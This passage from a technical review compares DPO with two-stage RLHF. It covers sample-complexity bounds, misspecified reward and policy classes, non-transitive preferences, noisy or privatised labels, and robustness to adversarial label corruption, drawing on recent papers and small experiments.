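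This leaves each method with a logistic regression with $d$ unknown weights. Shi and colleagues assume that all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the feature differences are of order $1/d$. For the sparse regression, they use results from Yao, He and Gastpar (2025). *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* proves that the best possible squared error is of order $k\log(d/k)/n$ for $k$ non-zero weights, compared with $d/n$ for unrestricted weights.

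The table gives Shi and colleagues' bounds, omitting constants. The reward error is the mean squared error of the predicted reward gaps on the compared pairs.

| Method | Squared reward error | Regularised regret |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, at most $k$ non-zero weights ($\ell_0$) | at most $k\log d/n$ | at most $\sqrt{dk\log d/n}$ |
| RLHF, penalty on absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | at most $\sqrt d\,(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ |
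| DPO, maximum likelihood | at most $d/n$ | at most $d/\sqrt n$ |
| DPO, lower bound for $n\ge d^2\log d$ | at least $d/n$ | at least $d^2/n$ |

### The advantage depends on the estimator

If a developer fits this reward model by ordinary maximum likelihood, the two methods again return the same policy, apart from any differences due to the norm limits. RLHF does better only if the developer fits the reward model with a method designed to find a sparse solution.

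Computing the $\ell_0$ estimator is infeasible because it requires a search over every set of $k$ features, and for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$ there are about $10^{85}$ such sets. The $\ell_1$ estimator adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which keeps the problem convex, but the guarantee that Shi and colleagues use for it is much weaker. Its reward error bound is below DPO's $d/n$ only when $n<d^2/(k\log d)$, and in that range $n$ is too small for the lower bound on DPO's error to apply. The $\ell_1$ bound therefore never proves an advantage over DPO, and neither does the corresponding regret bound.

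This weakness can probably be fixed. Yao and colleagues show that the $\ell_1$ estimator has error $k\log d/n$ under an extra condition on the covariance matrix. In the two-token task, the standard argument for $\ell_1$ penalties gives the same rate because the covariance eigenvalues are all of the same order. This argument requires a penalty of order $\sqrt{\log d/(dn)}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$ than the penalty in Shi and colleagues' theorem.

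At realistic levels of sparsity, a sparse reward model could moderately reduce the number of comparisons needed. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues' finding that an effective reward model on frozen features can have 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights non-zero. At those levels, $d$ is about 5 to 7.5 times $k\log(d/k)$, whatever the value of $d$. Ignoring constants, a sparse reward model would then need about an eighth to a fifth as many comparisons.

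DPO could exploit the same structure in principle. Since $\nu$ can be read from the feature map $\psi(a,b)$, one could restrict DPO to vectors $\theta$ for which $\theta-\nu$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. Shi and colleagues' lemma for weights that are sparse relative to a known vector then gives DPO an error of $k\log d/n$ as well. Their lower bound allows $\omega+\nu$ to be any vector within the norm limit, so it applies only to DPO estimators that treat $\nu$ as unknown. For a real language model, the corresponding restriction would require $v^*$ at every token, and computing $v^*$ means summing over all continuations. The separation therefore arises because the policy learner has no practical way to use a simple description of the task that the reward learner can use.

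In the "Let" and "The" example, the extra complexity in $q^*$ came from how the reference policy tends to continue. In the two-token task, the reference policy's second token is unrelated to the first, and the extra complexity comes from the feature map, which supplies the dense vector $\nu$. The proof shows that a sparse reward can have a dense $q^*$, but not that ordinary reference policies make this happen. Shi and colleagues say that their theorems do not extend directly to three or more tokens, although they expect the intuition to hold.

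### How many comparisons the regret theorem needs

The regret bounds in the table prove that RLHF is better only where its upper bound is below DPO's lower bound:

$$\sqrt{\frac{dk\log d}{n}}<\frac{d^2}{n},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n<\frac{d^3}{k\log d}.$$

The lower bound also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2\log d$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$, the range is empty because its lower limit is about 7 million comparisons and its upper limit is about 3 million. Without the logarithm, the lower limit would be about 1 million. For $d=4{,}096$ and the same $k$, the range runs from about 140 million to 165 million. Constants could move either limit considerably.

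The upper limit on $n$ exists only because the two regret bounds come from different arguments. Shi and colleagues bound RLHF's regret by a multiple of the reward error, but earlier sections showed that regularised regret is proportional to the square of the error when the error is small. In the two-token task, the squared-error argument gives a regret bound of $\beta dk\log d/n$ for RLHF with the $\ell_0$ estimator. DPO's lower bound is then larger than RLHF's bound by a factor of about $d/(k\log d)$ for every $n$ above $d^2\log d$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$, the factor is 2.9.

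DPO's lower bound is also weaker than an ordinary minimax bound, because the task can depend on the labels. For each dataset, the proof builds a vocabulary and a reference policy around the error in DPO's fitted weights. Nearly half of the tokens have features pointing along the error, and nearly half against it. For a vocabulary fixed in advance, the error need not line up with the features in this way, and large-sample theory gives maximum-likelihood DPO an average regret of order $d/n$ instead of $d^2/n$.

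RLHF can keep its advantage on a fixed vocabulary, though at a smaller scale. If, in every direction, the features vary about as much under the target policy as they do in the data, regularised regret scales with the squared reward error, so it is of order $d/n$ for DPO and $k\log d/n$ for RLHF with the $\ell_0$ estimator.

These bounds don't help to choose a method when there are only a few thousand comparisons. Because the weights have bounded length and the covariance eigenvalues are of order $1/d$, typical reward gaps in this task are only of order $1/\sqrt d$. With $d=1{,}000$, $\beta=1$, weights of length 1 and eigenvalues of exactly $1/d$, the typical gap is 0.03, and the better response wins 50.8% of comparisons. A model that gives every response the same reward therefore already has a squared error of order $1/d$. DPO's bound of $d/n$ is smaller than that only with more than $d^2$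 comparisons, or a million, and the sparse reward model's bound is smaller only with more than $dk\log d$, about 345,000. With fewer than 345,000 comparisons, neither method has a guarantee better than that of ignoring the labels.

### When judging is easier than generating

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes a more general version of the same idea. It starts by observing that neither fitting a reward model nor scoring new responses with it adds information about raters' preferences beyond the original labels, which makes it surprising that two-stage training so often beats DPO in practice.

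The paper first proves its version of the equivalence for matching model classes. Suppose the candidate rewards are exactly the log-probabilities $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ of policies in $\Pi$, and the best-fitting one is $\log\hat\pi$. With $\beta=1$ and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the optimal policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $e^r$. For $r=\log\hat\pi$ this is $\hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that maximum likelihood already found.

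With a reference policy, the second stage aims for a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\hat\pi$. This policy may fall outside $\Pi$ even if both factors belong to it, because normalising over whole responses changes the next-token probabilities in the complicated way that $v^*$ describes. The theorem for DPO therefore assumes that the best of all policies lies in $\Pi$. Both theorems also assume exact optimisation, and neither depends on the number of comparisons or on coverage.

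The paper proposes that two-stage training helps when judging a response is simpler than producing one, which would explain the difference seen in practice. In its maze example, learning the reward only requires seeing that raters prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while learning the policy directly requires comparisons that show which way to turn at every position.

Suppose training tends to find a simple reward when one fits the labels, and let $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$ be the set of such rewards. The second stage then computes the optimal policy for one of them, so the whole procedure searches only

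$$\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})=\{\text{policies in }\Pi\text{ that are optimal for some }r\in\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}\}.$$

DPO searches all of $\Pi$. The paper proves that RLHF instead selects the maximum-likelihood policy within $\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})$, provided the policy class contains the exact optimum for the fitted reward and the maximum-likelihood policy's implicit reward lies in $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$. The paper reports no known way to impose this restriction on DPO directly. Shi and colleagues' theorem is a special case in which the simple rewards are $k$-sparse and the estimator enforces that sparsity.

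Under the hypothesis, the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy everywhere. It should also disappear when producing a response is no harder than judging it. The paper's summarisation experiments are partly designed to test the second prediction.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The theorem about $\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})$ takes the set of simple rewards as given and does not involve sample size. With matched classes, there are as many candidate rewards as candidate policies, so a bound based on counting candidates gives both methods the same sample complexity, as the paper acknowledges. The claimed saving in samples has to come from a tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from fewer examples. The paper cites several possible reasons for this tendency, including a bias of gradient descent towards small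 weights, but does not derive a rate from any of them.

The policy can also be simpler than the reward. In the two-token task, if $\omega=\sigma-\nu$ for some sparse vector $\sigma$, the policy's weights $\omega+\nu$ are sparse and the reward's weights are dense. A sparse version of DPO would then have the advantage, by the same argument as before. Which case is closer to human preferences over text is an empirical question.

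A third objection is to the idea that DPO is harder because its model has to learn to generate good responses as well as judge them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to generate good ones. Suppose a task has right and wrong answers, and the implicit reward of every right answer must exceed that of every wrong one by at least $\delta$. Multiplying the reference probability of each right answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling achieves this, and raises the total probability of a right answer by at most that factor. If the reference policy succeeds once in a billion tries and $\delta/\beta=5$, the new policy ranks every pair of right and wrong answers correctly but succeeds only about once in 7 million tries.

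Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every vertex of a graph once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model trained on the same data, but the policy never generated a valid route.

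This is good evidence against the strong claim that DPO must learn to solve a task before it can judge answers to it. It is weaker evidence against the argument from soft values. If the reference policy would finish a partial response correctly with probability $p$, the recursion gives

$$\frac{v^*}{\beta}=\log\big(1+p\,(e^{\delta/\beta}-1)\big).$$

At $\delta/\beta=5$ this is 0.00015 for $p=10^{-6}$ and 2.8 for $p=0.1$. When the reference policy almost never succeeds, the soft value stays near zero until the last few tokens, and by then the policy only has to check whether the route is valid. The soft value matters much more on tasks that the reference policy sometimes gets right, which the Hamiltonian cycle test does not cover.

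Razin and colleagues offer a different explanation for why implicit rewards often rank responses less accurately. A separate reward model applies one weight vector to the network's internal representation of the whole response, so two responses with similar representations get similar rewards. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token in the response, so training that raises the reward for one response may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. They also construct cases in which an implicit reward provably fails on tokens that never appeared in training, while a separate reward model succeeds if its representations are well organised.

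In tests on six language models, implicit rewards were less accurate than separate reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but did as well or better when the test moved from general chat to mathematics and code. This pattern does not follow from the hypothesis that judging is easier than generating alone, since mathematics and code are where checking an answer should be easiest compared with producing it.

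## When the model classes or the labels break the assumptions

The guarantees so far mostly assume that the true reward or the optimal policy lies in the class being fitted, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If either assumption fails, more comparisons make the fit more precise, but it may converge to the wrong answer.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe what DPO converges to. Let $w(x,y,y')$ be the share of comparisons that involve a given prompt and pair of responses, and let $P_r$ be the preference probability under reward $r$. With unlimited labels, DPO's implicit reward is

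$$r_\infty=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F}\sum_{x,y,y'}w(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. The same formula holds for a separate reward model, which minimises the same loss over its own class. If $r^*$ is in $\mathcal F$, the minimum is zero and the weights $w$ don't matter as long as the pairs cover enough of the responses. Otherwise the class is misspecified, and the answer depends on which pairs the raters happened to compare.

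### Four cases with unlimited comparisons

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods on the penalised objective $J_\beta$ under the true reward, assuming exact optimisation and unlimited data. One problem with three responses, which they use in two of their proofs, illustrates all four combinations of adequate and inadequate model classes.

Responses A and B have reward 1, C has reward 0, and the reference policy produces each with probability 1/3. In a restricted class, C's features lie halfway between those of A and B. A restricted reward model must therefore give C the average of the rewards it gives A and B, and a restricted policy must give A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1 for some number $t$. The table shows $J_\beta$ at $\beta=0.1$.

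| Reward class | Policy class | RLHF | DPO | General result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 0.96 | 0.96 | Equal |
| Adequate | Restricted | 0.89 | 0.67 | RLHF is at least as good |
| Restricted | Adequate | 0.67 | 0.96 | DPO is at least as good |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal if the classes match, otherwise either can win |

In the second row, RLHF learns the correct reward and then optimizes it over the policy class. The best policy in that class has a large $t$ (or a large negative one) and gives one of the two good responses almost every time. DPO instead fits the preference probabilities. Raising $t$ improves the fit for A against C but worsens it equally for B against C, and raters are indifferent between A and B, so the best fit is $t=0$ and DPO returns the reference policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can fail to close this gap between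 RLHF and DPO.

The third row reverses the roles, with a restricted reward model and an unrestricted policy class. The reward model fits best when it gives all three responses the same reward, so reinforcement learning has nothing to improve. DPO recovers the optimum. A developer can often avoid this case by training a larger reward model, although fitting it takes more comparisons.

When both classes are inadequate, a smaller reward class can help by chance. Suppose the only reward function in the class assigns 1, −1 and 0 to A, B and C. The value for B is badly wrong, but with this reward function RLHF chooses A almost every time and reaches $J_\beta=0.89$, while DPO with the restricted policy class stays at 0.67.

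Shi and colleagues also explain why maximum likelihood can pick a poor reward from a misspecified class. If the policy is optimal for the fitted reward, improving its true value means reducing the squared error in reward gaps on pairs drawn from that policy. Maximum likelihood reduces a different error, measured on the pairs in the dataset. An adequate class can make both errors zero, but a restricted class forces a tradeoff between them. Sampling new pairs from the current policy brings the two errors closer together. For this reason, online DPO beats RLHF in a problem they construct with matched, inadequate classes.

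They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the restricted policy and the true reward, but worse with the full policy and the restricted reward model. With both restricted, RLHF again did worse, which they attribute to the weak reward model. The results agree with the theory, but the frozen policy still had hundreds of millions of trainable parameters, so freezing may have changed how easily the policy trained as well as what it could express.

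### What a restricted reward class adds to the bounds

Nika and colleagues put the cost of an inadequate reward class into their regret bounds. Suppose the best linear reward differs from $r^*$ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ on every response. Their bound for two-stage RLHF then gains a constant term of $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. The DPO bound gains

$$\min\Big\{2\epsilon_{\text{app}},\;O\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*_\beta)\big)\Big\},$$

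where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy for the penalised objective. If this KL divergence stays bounded as $\beta$ falls, setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ makes the term vanish as $n$ grows. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO has an advantage when the reward is not linear.

The condition can matter even when $\beta$ is small. By the identity in the opening section, the regularised regret of the best log-linear policy is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*_\beta)$. If the class has no policy close to the best one at low temperatures, the divergence can grow like $1/\beta$, in which case lowering $\beta$ leaves a constant error.

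Even a bounded divergence does not guarantee that DPO has low regret. In the three-response example with a restricted policy class, the divergence stays near $\log2$ because the best restricted policy gives one good response while the unrestricted optimum splits its probability between both, so the extra term vanishes as $\beta$ falls. DPO still returns the uniform policy and has regret of one third for every $\beta$, however many comparisons it gets. The bound applies to the best policy in the class, which a misspecified fit may not find.

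In this part of the paper, Nika and colleagues also assume that the regularised optimum is log-linear. Under that assumption $\pi_{\theta^*}=\pi^*_\beta$, so the extra term is zero and the result agrees with the third row of the table. The result is not a reason to prefer DPO when the policy class is too small.

The constant for RLHF has a similar weakness, because maximum likelihood may not find the reward with the smallest worst-case error. If the rewards of A, B and C are changed to $1/4$, 1 and 0 and the restricted reward class is kept, the best reward in the class with values between 0 and 1 is off by at most $1/3$. The bound on regret is then $2/3$ at $\beta=0$ with unlimited data. But if more than about 83% of the comparisons are between A and C, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the fitted reward ranks A first and the regret is $3/4$, which is above the bound.

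### A restricted policy and unbalanced comparisons

Gopalan and colleagues show that the same imbalance can make DPO produce a worse model than the one it started from. Their example uses the restricted policies above, with probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, and a uniform reference policy. A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, up to a constant, and most of the comparisons are between A and C.

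DPO's implicit reward gap between A and C is $\beta t$, so fitting those comparisons gives $t\approx1/\beta$. That fit raises A's probability and lowers B's, although B is the best response. At $\beta=5$, B's probability falls from 33% to 27% and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.94. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward would move $t$ in the opposite direction and raise the expected reward to about 1.04.

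DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of A with C exceed about 65% of the total, if the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. The data still cover every response, and the reference policy gives each one a third of the time, so DPO can fail despite good coverage when the policy class is too small.

The outcome is much better if the pairs are drawn from the reference policy. All three pairs are then equally common, and DPO moves towards B, with $\beta t\approx-0.43$. RLHF gives about $-0.5$ when $\beta$ is large. This near-agreement extends beyond the example. For small reward gaps, DPO approximately minimises the squared error in reward gaps over the compared pairs. Gopalan and colleagues show that RLHF at a large $\beta$ also projects the reward onto what the policy can express, with errors weighted by the reference policy. The two projections are nearly the same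 when the pairs come from the reference policy. At lower temperatures, the two methods can differ even with balanced pairs, as in the second row of Shi and colleagues' table.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an adjustable number $\delta(x,y)$ and adds it to the implicit reward in the loss. These numbers can absorb preferences that the policy cannot express. To keep them from absorbing everything, AuxDPO requires

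$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0 .$$

The constraint requires that no small policy update can increase the reward that $\delta$ represents. In the example, it forces A and B to have the same $\delta$ but leaves C's $\delta$ free. The policy itself must then produce the gap between A and B, so $2\beta t=-1$ and $t=-1/(2\beta)$, which is the RLHF answer at large $\beta$. This holds however often raters compared each pair, provided the comparisons connect all three responses.

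The general guarantee assumes unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently large $\beta$. As stated, it places AuxDPO's parameters within a fixed tolerance of RLHF's. This is a weak result because DPO and RLHF both stay close to the reference policy when $\beta$ is large. The example is better evidence, because in it AuxDPO corrects the direction of the update.

The practical version of AuxDPO has a further problem when there are few comparisons, because it estimates the constraint from the $2n$ responses in the dataset. If their gradient vectors are linearly independent, as is possible when the model has more than $2n$ parameters, the estimated constraint holds exactly only when every $\delta$ is zero, which makes AuxDPO the same as DPO. In practice AuxDPO uses a penalty instead of a hard constraint, so any difference from DPO depends on the penalty's strength.

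Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The difference does not by itself show that misspecification caused DPO's lower score.

### When the starting model prefers the worse response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods differ even without a restricted class. Write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y^w\mid x)-\log\pi(y^l\mid x)$ for how strongly a policy favours the preferred response. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

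$$\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}>-\frac{r^*(x,y^w)-r^*(x,y^l)}{\beta}.$$

This is the condition for the KL-penalised optimum to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other. For example, suppose the worse response is about 150 times as likely as the better one under the reference policy, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta=0.5$. The optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^2\approx7.4$, so the worse one is still about 20 times as likely.

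But with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and an unrestricted policy, DPO reaches the same optimum, so it also favours the worse response by about 20 to 1. The condition therefore does not distinguish the two methods in this setting. It shows when a policy that is optimal for both can still give the worse response more often than the better one because of the KL penalty.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck among policies that improve on the reference but still favour the worse response, because the gradient shrinks as the policy improves. In the example, the factor that scales the gradient for this pair falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.08 when the two responses are equally likely, which slows training but does not stop it. As the earlier comparison with IPO showed, long training on one label per pair is more likely to overshoot the optimum than to stop short of it.

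The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds constraints to the RLHF objective so that the policy favours the preferred response in absolute terms. The constraints change the target, which isn't always an improvement. A good 200-token answer usually has a much lower probability than a poor 20-token one because it is longer. If each pair has a single label, enforcing every label also enforces raters' mistakes, which make up about 27% of the labels at a reward gap of 1.

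### Preferences that no reward can represent

A larger model does not help if the preferences themselves do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of error. Let

$$f^*(y,y')=\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{P(y'\succ y)}$$

be the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, with the prompt left out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $f^*(y,y')=r^*(y)-r^*(y')$, so the log-odds around any three responses cancel. The curl measures how far they are from cancelling:

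$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3)=f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. It is zero exactly when some reward function reproduces all the preference probabilities.

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each log-odds is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, so the curl is 2.54 in one direction and −2.54 in the other. If the three responses are equally common, a random triple contains all of them with probability $2/9$, which gives $\mathcal I\approx1.44$. Weaker cycles, with shares of up to two thirds, can arise even if every rater is consistent, because different groups can rank the three responses differently.

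Preferences can also have non-zero curl without a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, the ranking is consistent but the curl is 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates imply that A would beat C about 84% of the time. A reward model can still rank the three responses correctly, but it cannot match all three probabilities.

Wills and colleagues bound the excess logistic loss, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. For a class $\mathcal S$ of scores,

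$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\text{excess loss}(s)\;\le\;\frac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{\mathcal I}{24},$$

where $\Delta_s(y,y')=s(y)-s(y')$ and $s^*(y)$ is the average log-odds of $y$ against a random response. A larger network can reduce the first term but not the second. If all true and fitted preference probabilities lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss of every score in the class is also at least

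$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I .$$

In the 70% cycle with three equally common responses, the best-fitting score is the same for all three. Its excess loss is 0.055, close to the upper bound of 0.060. The lower bound is about 0.022 for $\delta$ close to 0.3, and it becomes much weaker when some preferences are close to unanimous, because $\delta$ is then small.

For $n$ comparisons and scores clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$, the upper bound gains two terms that more data can reduce. One measures how easily the network class fits random noise. The other is

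$$2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. At $B=1$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $n=1{,}000$, this term alone is 0.18, three times the curl term in the cycle. The two become equal at about 9,300 comparisons. With a small dataset, then, estimation error can outweigh even a substantial cycle in this bound.

Two-stage RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same problem, because that model also gives each response one number. The rewards that it and DPO learn depend on how often raters compare each pair. If the three pairs in the cycle are equally common, both fit a constant reward. If raters rarely compare C with A, both learn the ranking A, B, C, although raters prefer C to A.

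Wills and colleagues convert their loss bounds into bounds on contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability relative to the other response than the reference policy does. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess loss.

This accuracy does not measure regret, and Wills and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish the quality of generated responses. For example, the policy from an earlier section that gives an unseen third response 99% of the time has perfect accuracy on the two compared responses but a very large regularised regret. When preferences contain a cycle, no true reward reproduces them, so regret in the usual sense is undefined. One alternative is to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, that policy gives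 the three responses equally often.

### Flipped and privatised labels

Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to raters' preferences, such as a careless click. Suppose each label flips independently with probability $q<1/2$. A response that raters prefer with probability $p$ then wins with probability

$$\tilde p=q+(1-2q)\,p .$$

If the developer knows $q$, replacing $\sigma(\cdot)$ with $q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(\cdot)$ in the likelihood removes the bias but does not restore the lost information. For a reward gap $z$, the information in one noisy label is $(1-2q)^2\sigma'(z)^2/[\tilde p(1-\tilde p)]$. The table gives this as a share of the information in a clean label.

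| Flip rate $q$ | Gap 0 | Gap 2 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 43% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 36% | 19% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 16% | 7% | 0.5% |

When 20% of preference labels are flipped, 1,000 comparisons of evenly matched responses carry about as much information as 360 with correct labels. Flips remove far more information when the reward gap between responses is large. The better response then almost always wins, so the size of the gap has to be estimated from its rare losses, which are hard to tell apart from the false losses that flips create.

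A developer who ignores the flips also gets a biased reward scale. With 10% flips, a reward gap of 5 produces the same win rate as a gap of 2.1 would without flips, and a gap of 10 produces the same win rate as a gap of 2.2. Because two apparent gaps of 2.1 don't sum to 2.2, random flips give the preferences a non-zero curl even if the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This error remains however many comparisons are collected, unless the developer models the flips correctly.

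Some systems flip labels deliberately to protect raters' privacy. In randomised response, the rater's device reports the true label with probability $e^{\nu}/(1+e^{\nu})$ and the opposite label otherwise, so nobody can be sure what the rater chose. A smaller $\nu$ gives more privacy. At $\nu=1$ the flip rate is 27%, and evenly matched pairs require about 4.7 times as many comparisons to give the same information as they would without flipping. At $\nu=0.5$ they require about 17 times as many.

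*Square χPO* (2025) adapts χPO to private and corrupted labels by replacing the logistic loss with a squared loss on preference probabilities. For labels privatised in this way, it keeps a guarantee under single-policy coverage with general policy classes. The squared loss lets the developer correct each label directly. If $o$ is 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise, the corrected label $(o-q)/(1-2q)$ has average $p$. The correction also multiplies the noise by $1/(1-2q)$, which is 2.2 at $\nu=1$, so a regret bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ grows by about the same factor.

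### Labels changed by an adversary

An adversary who can choose which labels to change does more harm than random flips, because there is no flip rate to correct for. *Square χPO* also has a guarantee for this kind of corruption. The squared loss helps because changing one label can alter a pair's loss by at most 1, while under DPO's logistic loss the change equals the size of the implicit reward gap, which has no limit.

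Suppose an adversary changes a share $\alpha$ of otherwise clean labels. This shifts any candidate's average squared loss by at most $\alpha$, so the candidate with the lowest loss on the corrupted labels has a clean loss at most $2\alpha$ above the minimum. Its mean squared error in preference probabilities is then of order $\alpha$, plus an estimation error that shrinks as $n$ grows. With single-policy coverage coefficient $C$ and bounded rewards, the same argument that converts reward error into regret gives a regret bound with a floor of order $\sqrt{C\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1\%$ and $C=5$, this floor is about 0.22, ignoring constants and the curvature factor.

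For some datasets, no method can avoid such a floor. If the best response appears in only 1% of the comparisons, an adversary who controls 1% of the labels can rewrite every label about it. The data then look the same as if that response were bad, so DPO, two-stage RLHF and pessimistic methods all have no way to tell the two cases apart. Collecting more comparisons does not help if the adversary's share stays the same.

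With private labels, an attack does more damage if it comes after the randomisation. If the adversary changes labels before the randomisation, the random flips weaken the attack and the correction restores it to its original size. If the adversary changes them afterwards, the correction enlarges the attack by a factor of $1/(1-2q)$. At $\nu=1$, changing 1% of the reported labels can shift the corrected average as much as changing 2.2% of the raters' original labels.

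## Experiments with small preference datasets

Testing the regret bounds directly would require training policies by both methods on datasets of different sizes and scoring their responses with the true reward. Nobody can observe that reward when the raters are people, so experimenters measure a model's accuracy on held-out comparisons or have another model judge the responses. They also often vary something other than the number of comparisons.

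| Experiment | Quantity varied | Outcome | Judge | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, sample size | Number of comparisons, 1,000 to 9,000 | Accuracy of the fitted reward | Dataset labels | 3 |
| Shi and colleagues, restricted models | Reward class, policy class, reward scale | Reward of the trained policy | Harmlessness model | 3 |
| Razin and colleagues | Wording and subject of the test responses | Accuracy of the fitted reward | GPT-4 for chat, correct answers for maths | 3 |
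| Barla and colleagues, language models | Ensemble size, passes over the data | Win rate against the starting model | Llama 3 70B | 1 |
| Barla and colleagues, small problems | Number of comparisons, coverage | Whether the policy finds the best response | Known reward | 5 in the test with 20 responses |

Accuracy on held-out comparisons can be a poor guide to regret. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses and the labels contain no noise. A reward model that puts the worst response first and ranks the other 99 correctly is wrong on only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so it is 98% accurate. But a policy that always gives the top-ranked response has the largest possible regret. Another reward model might put the best response first and rank the rest at random. It is only about 51% accurate, but the same kind of policy has no regret. Noisy labels also limit accuracy. If every pair had a reward gap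 of 1, even the true reward would agree with only 73% of the labels.

### Fitting a reward to 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons

Shi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the situation of a developer with few labels. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and reduced the dataset's comparisons to between 1,000 and 9,000. From the same starting model, they trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model whose token-prediction layer was replaced with a single linear output. The comparisons were labeled for which response was better and which was safer, and 2,000 of each kind were used for evaluation. On both kinds, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the training set shrank.

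This agrees with the direction of their sparse-reward theorem but does not test its explanation, because the experiment used the usual logistic loss for both models instead of a sparse estimator. The gap between any two errors that shrink like $1/n$ with different constants also grows as $n$ falls, whatever makes the constants differ.

The training settings may explain part of the gap. Both methods used the same learning rate, and Shi and colleagues say they did not tune the settings extensively. With log-linear models and plain gradient descent, DPO needs a learning rate $1/\beta^2$ times as large to learn at the same speed, or 100 times at $\beta=0.1$, so a shared rate could leave DPO undertrained. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data, which makes this less of a concern but does not rule it out, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward difference.

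Training length also varied with $n$. With three passes over the data and eight comparisons per update, training took 375 updates for 1,000 comparisons and 3,375 for 9,000. Finally, an accuracy near 70% on 2,000 comparisons has a standard error of about one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs, so a small gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Shi and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so the effect on regret is unknown. Aouad and colleagues' scaling experiment related true reward to the number of comparisons, but it did not compare two-stage RLHF with DPO.

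### Reward scale and restricted models

Shi and colleagues removed all label noise from their tests of restricted model classes, whose results appear in the previous section. They gave online DPO the exact preference probability for every pair, computed from the harmlessness model that served as the true reward. Each run used 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation. For the second stage of RLHF, they replaced PPO with a regression that fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to the reward model's gaps on newly generated pairs.

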